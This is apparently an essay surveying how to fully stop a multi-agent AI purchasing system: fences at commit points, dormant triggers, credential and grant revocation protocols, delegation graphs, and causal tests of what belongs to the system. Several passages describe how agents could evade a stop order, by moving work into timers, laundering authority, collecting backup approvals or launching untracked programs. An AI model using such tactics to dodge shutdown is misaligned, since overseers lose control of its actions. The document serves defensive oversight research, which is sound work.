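The first rule is to put a fence at the point where actions take effect. The fence is a check that refuses requests from stopped work, and it doesn't need to find or kill the processes behind them. If the manager cancels the run at 14:00, a forgotten thread may keep computing all afternoon, but the fence will refuse its order. Cancelling the run also drops any actions waiting for approval, so nothing happens if a colleague clicks "approve" the next morning.

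With the gate in place, no effect got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In the customer-service benchmark, the gate blocked no legitimate actions and added about a millisecond to each write. Khan proved that the safety rules hold for a model of the gate's logic, and found no difference between that model and the running code over 12 million random operations.

This works only if every tool that affects the outside world waits for the gate's release before acting, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool can act without release, and no error appears. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block all network traffic from the tools except to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time anyone uses it. Network rules don't cover tools that write to shared files or pass data to other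 programs on the same machine, so those tools need separate restrictions.

The gate cannot recall an effect it has already released. If it released helper B's deposit at 13:59:58, the cancellation at 14:00 comes too late, even if the bank hasn't finished processing the payment. The gate should stop calls 4 and 5, provided the queue server's tools also submit their calls to it.

The 02:00 job is harder to stop because the gate refuses effects according to the run they belong to, and the job will start a new run that nobody has cancelled. The gate will release the new run's orders unless that run carries the old one's identity or someone has told the gate to refuse both. Zhan and colleagues found a related limit to cancelling calls. When the alarm went off in their tests, a stop could still have prevented 76 harmful effects, but only one of them had been issued. The other 75 would have come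 from work that had not yet run.

### Work that is dormant at the moment of the stop

A dormant job has nothing running now but will start when something happens. The 02:00 job is the simplest kind, since it waits only for a time. Others wait for an event. A webhook is an address that an outside service contacts to report news, and software behind the address can start an agent in response. Ghumare notes that A2A's version needs no open connection, so it can report on a task long after the agent that requested the task has gone. The A2A specification requires the webhook's registration to last until the task completes or someone deletes the registration. If the freight company reports a delayed truck at 16:00, that message could start an agent to book another truck.

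A run waiting for approval is also dormant. The framework has saved its state, and someone can resume it with a click hours later. With durable execution, the workflow survives even if the machine shuts down, which is why developers choose engines that provide it. In one of Khan's Temporal tests, the worker running the workflow shut down, and a new worker picked up the saved history and continued after receiving the decision.

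One could argue that a dormant job lies outside the system. It is only an entry in a scheduler's table, which computes nothing and holds no plan, so there is nothing to halt. There also seems to be no clear limit if the system includes everything that might restart the work. The manager could start the ordering system again tomorrow, but nobody would say that the manager must halt for the system to have stopped.

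The manager would have to make a new decision to resume the work, but the 02:00 job will run without one. A workable test is that a dormant job is part of the system if it would resume the stopped work without a new decision by someone with the authority to make it. By this test, the scheduler entry is part of the system, and so is a webhook registration that would wake a buying agent. The scheduler itself runs jobs for the whole company and is not part of the system, so the manager only has to delete one line from its table.

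This test depends on what the job will do, so it gives a different answer from lineage in at least two cases. First, the agent that will run at 02:00 doesn't exist at 14:00, so no record of started agents can contain it, and when it does start, its parent will be the scheduler. Second, if the IT department set up the job a year ago to start purchasing every night, nothing in the ordering system created it, but it will still undo the manager's order.

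Leaving dormant jobs out would also make the boundary easy to game. An agent, or a developer in a hurry, could move any unfinished work into a timer set for a minute later. During that minute the system would have no running process and no queued call, so it would pass a test that checked only for those.

### Saved instructions and shared memory

Notes that an agent has saved for later are a harder case, because a file does nothing until something reads it. Once the 02:00 job is deleted, the orchestrator's notes can sit on a disk indefinitely. But if someone restarts the system for another purpose and the notes include "pallets still to buy", the new run may buy the pallets, even though the manager stopped that purchase and nobody has approved it since.

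Lu therefore counts saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations among what a coordinated shutdown has to deal with, and recommends reviewing any saved state that a restarted system will use. Moving saved notes to a place where no agent reads them seems better than deleting them, because they may contain the only list of task numbers for unfinished calls. Clearing storage may also not be enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which newly started agents resumed the activity after the runs had been halted and the shared store cleared.

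Memory that several agents share can carry the work to agents outside the boundary. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service. A planner gave an assistant a schedule containing a bad entry, and the error passed through the assistant's conversation memory to every later request. Blocking the schedule at its source 15 seconds after the assistant began serving requests did not help, because the schedule's effects were already in memory. An average of 13 wrong lamp commands still followed, the same as when the researchers did nothing.

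The same thing could happen with helper C. If helper B wrote "supplier X has agreed to a 10% discount" into a memory that helper C reads, helper C may use it that afternoon in the other team's contracts. The manager never meant to stop that work, so it would be wrong to stop helper C, though correcting the note might be right. If the note was instead an instruction to place orders, anything that has begun to follow it is continuing the stopped work, and Lu says such work may have to stop too. Finding that work requires a record of what each helper read. Zhan and colleagues keep such a record and use it to trace forward from a faulty output to the tasks that used it.

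### Why triggers come first

A job that starts when a regular signal stops usually exists for reliability. In many companies, a monitoring program expects a message from an important service every minute or so and starts a standby copy if several fail to arrive. If the ordering system has such a monitor, killing the orchestrator at 14:00 will start a second one at perhaps 14:03, because the monitor responds to a shutdown the same way it responds to a crash.

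Lu concludes that whoever stops the agent must disable the trigger first. No other order works reliably for this kind of job. Lu adds that if the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

Order matters less for other triggers, but there are still reasons to disable them first. While the manager is working through the list of helpers, a timer might restart one that the manager has already killed. Cancelling a task can also generate events. In A2A, a change in a task's state can send a message to the webhook, and the program that receives "canceled" from one supplier may respond by ordering from another. Deleting the webhook registration before cancelling the task prevents this, and the manager's software can still request the task's final status.

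Running agents can create new triggers as well as new helpers, so the shutdown software should block new schedules and webhook registrations when it blocks new helpers, and then disable the existing triggers. After that it can cancel the run at the gate, kill the agents and follow up on calls still in progress. If the orchestrator's regular signal passes through the gate, cancelling the run any earlier would cut off that signal, and the monitor would start the standby copy while the manager is still looking for the trigger.

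Some triggers should stay active. A program that releases the truck booking when the orchestrator stops responding would help the manager, and disabling it could cost the company the freight charge. The manager needs to know what each trigger starts, so someone has to record this when the agent or developer sets it up. Lu proposes that the software environment keep such records, including scheduled tasks and the permissions behind them, where the agents cannot change them.

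If nobody kept a record of the triggers and the agents are doing harm, searching for triggers first may take too long, because helper A keeps buying during the search. Killing the orchestrator at once risks a restart, but the manager can watch for the standby copy and kill that too.

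## External services and delegated credentials: drawing the line by authority

The freight company will still charge for the truck at 18:00, even after the manager has disabled the triggers, killed the agents and cleared the queue, because it holds a permission to charge. The manager's company gave that permission to the ordering system, which passed it to the freight company.

Another criterion places a part inside the boundary if it can still act on permission that came from the stopped system's grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. The ordering system's grant, for example, might allow it to buy warehouse supplies up to a monthly limit. The orchestrator passes pieces of that grant to helpers and outside services, usually as credentials, which are passwords,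 tokens or keys that a service accepts as proof of permission.

This rule handles some cases that lineage could not. When helper B asks marketing's translation agent to write to twelve suppliers, the letters are inside the boundary but the agent is outside, because the agent does the rest of its work on marketing's permission. The rule also closes a gap in Khan's gate, which blocks effects according to the run that produced them and would therefore let the 02:00 job's new run place orders. A check based on the grant would stop those orders regardless of the run.

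### Why revoking a credential leaves effects behind

Revoking a credential ends the permission it carries, but Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect depends on how far the operation has progressed. Revoking access to a database blocks later reads but does not stop an agent from using data it has already copied. Revoking the credential behind a submitted request does not cancel the request, and nothing can recall information that has reached its recipient.

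In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, the remote worker could still produce its effect after the operator had cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the local process exit. All three steps had succeeded, so the operator had no error message to investigate.

In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) produced the same kind of late effect in real software. Each test held a piece of work after it passed its permission check, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for the service to report success, and then released the work.

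| Service | What looked finished | What still happened | With a repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | The permission was gone, and a new request failed | The held request saved its data in 30 of 30 trials | 0 of 30, with a second permission check during the request |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | The deletion of the permission was complete | The old request added its message in 10 of 10 trials | 0 of 10, with a fence |
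| NATS, which passes messages between programs | The queue's counters stood at zero | A program that already had a message published its result in 30 of 30 trials | 0 of 30, after waiting for the program to finish |

Because Santos-Grueiro held the work back on purpose, the counts show that these gaps exist, not how often ordinary timing exposes them.

It is also easy to treat a Kafka permission as ended too soon. Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka counted revocation as finished once every server had applied the change. That stopped new uses, but a request that had already passed its check could still write its message. The repair records which version of the permission each request was checked against, refuses new requests under the old version, and reports success only when the older requests have finished.

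In a small test deployment, the full version of this fence lowered throughput by 15% to 19% but did not block unrelated requests. When the testers held one old request for at least 1.5 seconds, unrelated work finished before it in all four runs, compared with none when they used a cruder gate that blocked the whole server.

### Roots, epochs and sets of support

A fence of this kind closes only one service, but the ordering system has used several, and work can pass between them. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for such cases that retires a grant everywhere and produces evidence that the grant is gone.

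They call the original grant a root. Each root has a counter, its epoch, and every permission derived from the grant refers to an exact version of it:

a = ⟨r, e, h⟩

Here r is the root, e is the epoch, and h is a digital fingerprint of the grant. If the purchasing grant is in epoch 7, everything the ordering system holds or has handed out, including the freight booking, depends on purchasing at epoch 7.

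A carrier is anything that can preserve, pass on or use this authority. Zhu and Wang's list includes tasks, child processes, sessions, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, webhooks, reservations and retry records. Few of these are agents, so the criterion can extend to the freight company's database, where there is no lineage to trace.

Some work rests on more than one grant. To show how the grants combine, the protocol records, for each carrier, every minimal set of grants that would be enough to authorize it. In the ordering system, let P be the purchasing grant, T the other team's grant and F an approval from the finance department. Two of the rows below add work that is new to the example.

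| Piece of work | Sets that are enough | When P ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The freight booking | {P} | It must end |
| Helper C's check of a pallet contract, for the ordering system | {P} | It must end |
| Helper C's check of a lease, for the other team | {T} | It continues |
| Helper C's check of a supplier contract that both want | {P} or {T} | It may continue under T |
| A large payment that needs purchasing and finance | {P, F} | It must end |

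A plain list of the grants behind each piece of work would not distinguish the last two rows. If the software required every grant for both, it would stop a check that the other team is entitled to. If it required only one, the payment would go out on finance's approval alone.

The record also states which set the work is using. If helper C began the shared contract check under P, the availability of T does not by itself authorize the rest of the check. The software must make a new authorization decision and replace P with T in one indivisible step, which Zhu and Wang call a rebind. T must be current at that moment, and the remaining operation must stay the same, with no wider effects than before. The rebind produces a single-use receipt, and helpers that C has started do not inherit the result.

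Storing who may do what at 14:00 isn't enough. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) shows that two histories can lead to identical current permissions and still require opposite decisions after the same revocation. For example, helper C might have received access to a contract folder from the orchestrator and, separately, from the other team. Or the other team might have received its access from the orchestrator before passing it to C. C's access looks the same in both cases, but it should survive the end of the purchasing grant only if the other team's access was its own. The paper also reports that language models gave wrong answers about permissions even when they had a valid record, which is a good reason to leave the decision to an ordinary program.

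### The cut at 14:00 and the fences that follow

The manager's order takes effect as a cut, a single transaction in the ledger of grants. It retires epoch 7 and moves the counter to 8. The same transaction fixes the list of what the shutdown must cover (services, channels and places where effects happen) and the list of messages between services that already carry epoch 7's authority.

From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge a permission under epoch 7. Moving to epoch 8 does not grant any permissions, because somebody has to issue them separately. This blocks the 02:00 job, provided the grant system does not automatically issue a new grant whenever the orchestrator starts. If it does, the job would undo the stop overnight without breaking any of the protocol's rules.

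The cut does not automatically apply to outside services. A helper or queue record that already has authority under epoch 7 can still use it with any service that has not been notified of the cut. Each service therefore has to install its own fence by confirming that the cut is genuine, writing the fence into its log, and refusing every later request that relies on epoch 7.

The protocol never compares clocks between companies. If helper B's pallet order enters the supplier's log before the supplier's fence, the order counts as accepted, even if it arrived a minute after the manager's cut. The supplier must then produce a receipt giving the operation, the authority it used and its place in the log before the fence. Orders accepted earlier but still open at 14:00 also need receipts, because without them a late order could be mistaken for a legitimate one.

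Whether a fence stops the freight charge depends on where the freight company's commit point lies. If its software checks the customer's permission again before charging at 18:00, a fence installed by then stops the charge. If the booking itself was the commitment and the charge follows automatically, the fence comes too late. Zhu and Wang treat later settlement as part of a commitment already made, so the freight company would issue a receipt for the booking and the grant could count as fully retired, but the customer would still pay. The manager would also need to cancel the booking, using someone's current authority.

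Closing the company's account with the freight company would also stop the charge, but it would probably strand other departments' trucks. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority over an account without closing the account, and that revoking that authority should stop pending automated actions as well as invalidate credentials.

### Messages between providers, and three verdicts

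To keep track of work in transit between services, the problem that termination detection solves for ordinary programs, Zhu and Wang give every transfer its own permanent identifier. The sender records sending it. The receiving side must record exactly one ending: it accepted the message into a listed piece of work, its fence refused the message, or the message expired under a deadline that the service enforces. The protocol then compares three collections of identifiers:

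sent = fixed at the cut = ended

The protocol compares identifiers rather than counts because the totals would still match if the freight company had lost one message and recorded another twice.

Each service signs a statement describing its fence, its remaining work, its receipts and its messages. A separate program combines the statements and reaches one of three verdicts, testing for them in this order:

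1. Not quiescent, if the evidence establishes a specific remaining problem, such as an open reservation, a message that nobody has accounted for, or an effect that a service accepted after its fence.
2. Indeterminate, if no such problem is known but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
3. Quiescent, if every service on the list has provided complete and consistent evidence.

This order keeps a missing report from hiding a known problem. If the freight company confirms that the booking is still open and the supplier doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", and the manager knows which company to call first. A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". This seems the right default for a shutdown, though one unreachable supplier can leave the manager without a final answer indefinitely.

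Zhu and Wang proved that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong under nine assumptions. The most demanding assumptions are that the list covers every route to an effect, that the records of support are complete, and that every service's fence works. Even after such a verdict, the orchestrator could wake at 02:00 and draft orders until morning, as long as every service rejected them.

### What the tests of the protocol showed

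Zhu and Wang built the ledger and ran it through 17 cases. In the central cases, a separate worker process scheduled an effect before the testers did anything to stop it. The testers then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the effect anyway. The groups differed only in what else the testers had done.

| What the testers did | Cases | Late effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
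| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also blocked the effect after the ledger restarted, and when a process with an outdated copy of the ledger attempted it. Two cases with missing evidence ended as indeterminate. In another case, the software switched work from one grant to a second, current one, and the work continued. The ledger rejected work that needed two grants but presented only one. All 17 cases matched their registered outcomes.

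A checker that shared no code with the ledger reached the same result on all 17 records. The testers then altered records in 44 ways and recalculated the fingerprints so that each altered record looked internally consistent. For instance, they moved a message to after the cut or inserted a valid entry from a different case. The checker rejected all 44, which it could only do by checking whether the events made sense.

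The whole experiment ran locally, with harmless records standing in for orders and payments. It gives good evidence that the rules are precise enough to program. It also shows that the fence is the part that stops a late effect, but offers no evidence that a freight company's software could supply one. Santos-Grueiro's repairs show that three widely used services can close particular paths, but each test covered one service on its own.

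### Ending a whole branch or a single link

Simpler systems decide who loses permission without fully tracing every effect. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between agents and their tools. Before each action that moves data, the program checks a capability, which is a permission record that agents cannot forge. A capability names its holder and specifies the purpose, kinds of data, operations and destinations it covers, and how much further the holder may delegate. When an agent delegates, the new capability can be narrower than its own but not wider.

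Revoking a capability in DelegateGuard revokes everything derived from it, and the program also refuses any action whose capability has a revoked ancestor. Tran-Truong and colleagues wanted this because frameworks keep queues of work, so a worker may wake after someone has cancelled the task that created it. They tested this in five office workflows by cancelling the orchestrator's task and then having a worker attempt an action that had been legitimate before the cancellation. A fixed list of approved destinations allowed all five actions because the destinations were still on it. DelegateGuard refused all five, and each check took one to two microseconds.

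Revocation also worked when the original grant was too broad. In another test, the researchers added an unnecessary external destination to the grant, and 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard blocked only the attacks that used revoked permission.

Cutting off a whole branch suits helpers A and B, whose only authority comes from the orchestrator. It is dangerous for helper C if the records treat C as a single item on the ordering system's branch. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, therefore revoke a link instead of a branch. If G is the graph of who delegated to whom, and reach(G) is the set of agents that some chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point, then removing link e takes authority away from

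reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that lose all authority when the link is removed. The orchestrator, A and B lose theirs if the manager removes the link from the company's purchasing authority to the orchestrator. Helper C keeps its authority because a chain from the other team still reaches it.

Liu and colleagues ran workflows in LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, and replayed the withdrawal of individual links. In 320 withdrawals, an agent had another valid parent. VERA kept the agent in all of them, while cutting the whole branch always removed it. Both results follow from how the rules work, so the more informative finding is how often agents have several parents. This happened in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input. The researchers built those workflows themselves, but they also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications by other developers,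 and 31 of those graphs contained a step with more than one parent.

A rule that follows links only within one organization's records makes the opposite mistake. In all 880 withdrawals whose consequences crossed into another organization, it missed agents that should have lost authority. In the ordering system, such a rule would not follow links into the freight company's records.

Revoking links one at a time can also fail when two people act at once. Suppose the other team's manager stops its work at 14:00 too. Removing only the ordering system's link to C leaves C with permission through the other team's link, and removing only the other team's link leaves C with permission through the ordering system's. Software that calculates each withdrawal separately and combines the answers will therefore leave C running with nobody's permission. Liu and colleagues found this error in about 21% of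 nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. Removing all the links first and then calculating what can still be reached avoids it.

VERA assumes that authority from any one parent is enough, so it does not cover a payment that needs approval from both purchasing and finance. It also relies on other software to notify services when an agent loses its authority, and the agent can go on acting until the services it uses receive that notice.

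### What helper C may keep

VERA establishes that C still has authority, but not which of its tasks may continue. Zhu and Wang settle this by attaching the sets of support to each task instead of to the agent. If C is halfway through a pallet contract for the ordering system at 14:00, that task ends but C keeps running.

DelegateGuard can probably make a similar division, although Tran-Truong and colleagues did not test this case. Each of its capabilities has at most one parent, so C would hold a separate capability from each team, and revoking the ordering system's capability would leave the other in place.

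Either way, C has to keep the two teams' work separate from the start. If C runs as one session with one access token for the contract archive, the archive can't distinguish one team's requests from the other's, and the manager must either stop C entirely or trust it to drop the right team's work.

### Services that cannot be inspected

Suppose the freight company offers no way to query a booking, install a fence or set an expiry. Zhu and Wang prove that no analysis of the other evidence can then establish whether the company still holds a delayed charge from the ordering system. By assumption, an outside observer sees the same evidence whether the company holds one delayed charge or nothing. An observer who answers "quiescent" is wrong if a charge is pending, and one who never gives that answer misses the case where nothing is pending, so the only sound verdict is "indeterminate".

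Some services offer the necessary control, but the agent's tool does not expose it. GitHub, which hosts software code, lets a caller specify that a change be merged only if it is still the version that someone reviewed. Santos-Grueiro found that the tested version of GitHub's MCP tool lacked this option, and in a trial run it merged a change that had been altered since the review. Across 20 operations on several services, the tools kept the relevant control in 11, dropped it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different point in five. Shutdown software should therefore contact services directly where it can, rather than through the agents' tools.

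An unresolved request also affects what other agents may do. If nobody knows whether helper B's deposit went out, Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request and counting it against the task's limit until the service confirms what happened. Otherwise a replacement system could start the next morning with the full budget and pay the deposit again.

A company can also reduce the permissions left over when a shutdown order comes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares coding agents whose temporary permissions close when a subtask ends with agents whose permissions stay open. The two versions matched on task success and on every decision before the closing point, and differed only in whether the old permission still worked afterwards. Ordinary testing would therefore be unlikely to reveal the leftover permission.

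### Permission from somewhere else

The authority criterion covers only what came from the grant. Suppose helper B used a free trial to open an account on a supplier's website and set up an automatic weekly order, with payment on delivery. Whoever has the password controls the account, and it doesn't depend on any company credential, so retiring epoch 7 doesn't affect it. The list of services fixed at the cut won't include the supplier unless someone knew about the account. Zhu and Wang state that their proof doesn't cover routes missing from the list, so the verdict could be "quiescent" while the weekly orders continue. Lineage would at least lead the manager to helper B, whose notes may mention the account.

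An agent that breaks into a system uses access that nobody granted, and this is a realistic possibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models.

An agent can also misstate the source of its authority. Helper C could finish the pallet contract and record the work under the other team's grant. Zhu and Wang call this laundering, and their rule for switching grants is meant to prevent it, since editing a label produces no valid receipt. That protection depends on records that the agents cannot alter. DelegateGuard's prototype is more exposed because agents declare for themselves which kinds of data an action will move. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this weakness, a false declaration did not give an agent any new destination, but it did help confidential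 text leave through a destination that was already approved.

The hardest case involves no false records. At 13:50, helper A asks the maintenance department whether it would like pallets too, and someone there approves an order. The pallet purchase now has a second grant that is sufficient on its own. At 14:00 the software retires the purchasing grant and, following all the rules, switches the order to maintenance's grant. It then returns a verdict of "quiescent", and the pallets still arrive on Thursday.

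The criterion depends on who gave permission, not on who arranged for it. Maintenance had the right to buy pallets, so one could say the criterion worked here. But it would give the same result for an agent that collected approvals from several departments in advance to protect its work from a stop order.

Technical records may not show whether maintenance's approval was valid. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether someone validly granted the legal authority behind it. If the person who clicked "approve" had no power to spend the department's money, the order had no second grant, and the software could not have detected this.

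## Causal control as the test of what belongs to the system

The authority criterion did not cover maintenance's pallet order because it depends on who gave permission, regardless of who arranged the purchase. A causal criterion places a part inside the boundary if the system's decisions determine what that part does, whoever gave permission.

The best-known version of this test comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The book adopts the convention that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The rule that produces an agent's rewards belongs to the environment even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the agent cannot rewrite it.

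This test usually puts the boundary between agent and environment inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment, and so do an animal's muscles. The textbook also lets the boundary depend on the purpose of the analysis. Someone modeling a driver could define the driver's actions as pressure on the pedals, torque at the tires, muscle twitches or choices of destination.

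### What the orchestrator controls absolutely

Applying the convention to the orchestrator at 14:00 gives a very small system. The orchestrator controls its next output and can rewrite its notes, but it cannot change helper A arbitrarily, because A's model determines how A responds to any message.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives an exact definition of this kind of control. A Cartesian frame is a table with one row for each option a in the agent's set A and one column for each possible state e of the environment E. The entry a · e is the world that results. If S is a set of worlds, such as all those in which a certain email goes out, then:

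- The agent can ensure S if some a gives a · e ∈ S for every e.
- The agent can prevent S if some a gives a · e ∉ S for every e.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

The test of causal control can be applied to call 5, the orchestrator's email to a customer, first while it waits in the queue and then after the queue server has passed it to the mail provider.

| Stage | Orchestrator's choice | If a recall would arrive in time | If a recall would arrive too late |
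| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queued | Delete the entry | No email | No email |
| Queued | Leave it | Email | Email |
| Sent to the provider | Ask for a recall | No email | Email |
| Sent to the provider | Do nothing | Email | Email |

While the email is in the queue, the orchestrator controls its delivery because it can either ensure or prevent it. Once the email leaves the queue, the orchestrator can still ensure delivery but can no longer prevent it. A system boundary based on absolute control would therefore exclude the email call just when it becomes hard to stop.

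Adding a single possible environment can also take away an agent's absolute control. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella. If a meteor might strike before the agent is born, the agent controls nothing, since it cannot rule out the meteor. Similarly, if the queue server might be down when the orchestrator tries to delete the email, the orchestrator no longer controls even a queued email. The theory's "assume" operation removes the columns for such environments from the table, but somebody has to decide which failures to ignore.

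Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between an agent's actions and its observations can shift as the agent's control grows. That may suit a program learning a skill, but it works badly for shutdown. A helper that always obeyed the orchestrator would move inside the boundary, and one that had begun ignoring instructions would move out, even though the disobedient helper is more worrying.

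### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker notion of influence. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent under this definition because it would charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

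To turn this into an experiment, they draw a causal graph, in which points stand for variables and arrows for direct influence. Ordinary variables describe what happens on one occasion. Each also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. (Carey and Everitt's formal model of shutdown uses causal graphs from the same family.)

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

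- going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- going left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

If the experimenters change q to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the two numbers swap and the mouse starts going left. So the mechanism of U, which contains q, influences the mechanism of D, the mouse's rule for choosing.

The full procedure repeats this for every pair of variables and then sorts the results:

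1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other changes.
2. To find the decisions, cut a variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse's choice no longer moved it, the mouse would stop adjusting to the position of the cheese, so D is a decision.
3. To find the goals, take each variable whose mechanism the mouse adjusts to, cut it off from everything it affects, and see whether the mouse still adjusts. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse goes on adjusting to where the cheese is likely to be. Getting the cheese is therefore the goal.
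4. Put decisions and goals that these arrows connect into the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right graph under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally and that the experimenters can change any mechanism in a way the agents can respond to.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history the experimenters include. An installed thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if the heater began cooling the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. A frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent either, because it wouldn't adapt to such a change, but the training process that produced it is.

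The language models inside helpers A and B are also frozen, but the helpers can still read new information. If helper A reads that its supplier has started shipping empty boxes, it will probably buy elsewhere. So A probably counts as an agent while it is running.

### Testing whether a part belongs

A similar experiment can test whether a part belongs to the system. The tester changes what the orchestrator decides, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the part behaves differently. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate* (2026) applies a test like this to language-model agents that send each other internal representations instead of text. The testers replace one agent's message with a different one, such as a message of similar length produced for another question, and leave the receiving agent's context, model and prompt unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the content of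 the message made no difference in that case.

The test requires changing the message between the agents while every other path between them stays the same. This would be hard in the ordering system because the orchestrator also influences helper A through the stock database. Testers who swapped only the messages could wrongly conclude that A was independent.

The table gives the likely results for each part, judged by how the parts work and not by any actual experiment.

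| Part | Is it an agent, as Kenton and colleagues define one? | Would a different decision by the orchestrator at 14:00 change what it does? | Would a different decision at launch have changed it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper A | Probably | Yes, if it reads new messages or the orchestrator can kill it | Yes |
| Helper B | Probably | Yes, through helper A or a kill command | Yes |
| Helper C | Probably | Only its work for the ordering system | Only its work for the ordering system |
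| Call 2, the deposit in flight | No | Perhaps, if a cancellation arrives in time | Yes |
| Call 5, the queued email | No | Yes, by deletion | Yes |
| The 02:00 job | No | Yes, if the orchestrator can edit the schedule | Yes, if the orchestrator created it |
| Freight service | Yes, as a company | It may honor a cancellation | The booking, but not the company |

The clerk and the courier are agents on this definition, though whether a request controls a person is a harder matter.

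These answers for 14:00 hold only while the orchestrator is running. Once the manager kills it, it makes no decisions for other parts to depend on. If the test is applied at 14:00:01, a second after the kill, the orchestrator controls no other part, and the boundary contains only a program that has already exited.

### Counting agents and listing parts

*Discovering Agents* addresses how many agents there are and what their goals are. A manager carrying out a stop order needs a list of the parts to halt, and neither the agents nor the list can be reliably worked out from the other.

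Suppose the company also runs a fixed script that orders 400 cartons every night. If the supplier started sending half-empty boxes, the script would still order 400 the next night. Its rule doesn't change in response to the world, so it isn't an agent and the procedure would not identify it. But it does the ordering system's work, and cartons will keep being ordered if it is left on. Including the developer who wrote the script doesn't solve this, because the two may form an agent together, but sending the developer home would not stop the script.

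Conversely, the carton supplier is certainly an agent. It raises its prices when demand grows, and it would appear in any good causal graph of the company's purchasing. But it doesn't have to close for the ordering system to be off.

Even within one system, the number of agents identified depends on how detailed the graph is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. On a detailed graph, the procedure identifies two agents, because the actor's objective is a high estimate and the critic's is an accurate one. A coarser graph of the same system shows a single agent, and they accept both results as correct. If the orchestrator had one model choosing suppliers and another scoring them, the manager would have the same two models to halt under either graph.

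The procedure can also merge agents that should be separate. When a person and a robot work toward exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge and hope to fix. If a manager and the orchestrator had exactly the same goal of keeping the warehouse full, the procedure could place the manager in the same agent as the system under the stop order.

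### Control at launch and control at the stop

The membership test has a different problem, which better experiments wouldn't solve. At 13:50 the orchestrator starts a program on a rented server that will buy packing tape from the cheapest supplier every hour until Friday. The program reads no messages, and the orchestrator has no command for killing it. Let K(t) be the share of the program's later purchases that a different decision by the orchestrator at time t would change:

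K(13:50) = 100%
K(14:00) = 0%

The tape program is part of the system if the test is control at the moment of launch, but not if the test is control at the moment of the stop, and the tape arrives in either case.

One argument for measuring causal control at the moment of the stop is that the orchestrator could influence the tape program only until launch, so halting it now does nothing to the program. Similarly, a person who posts a letter doesn't remain connected to it. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in their mathematics, between changing the world before an agent settles on its policy and changing it afterward. Only the earlier change gives the agent a chance to adapt.

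But measuring control at the moment of the stop encourages bad design. The fewer messages the helpers read, the smaller the system becomes under this test, so a developer could reduce the ordering system to one short program that launches everything else and keeps no track of it.

Cartesian frames show why this works. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the division between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide the same situation. The paper describes an operation called externalizing, which moves some of an agent's choices into its environment. Let x be the orchestrator's remaining choices, y the choice of tape suppliers, z everything else, and f(x, y, z) the resulting world.

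| | The agent chooses | The environment supplies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the launch | x and y | z | f(x, y, z) |
| After the launch | x | y and z | f(x, y, z) |

The function f is the same in both rows, so the same tape purchases remain possible. But externalizing never adds to what an agent controls, and usually reduces it. If, after the launch, some x guarantees an outcome whatever y and z turn out to be, then before the launch the orchestrator could have guaranteed that outcome by choosing the same x with any y. The same argument applies to outcomes that x can prevent. An orchestrator can give away control of the tape without reducing the amount the company will receive.

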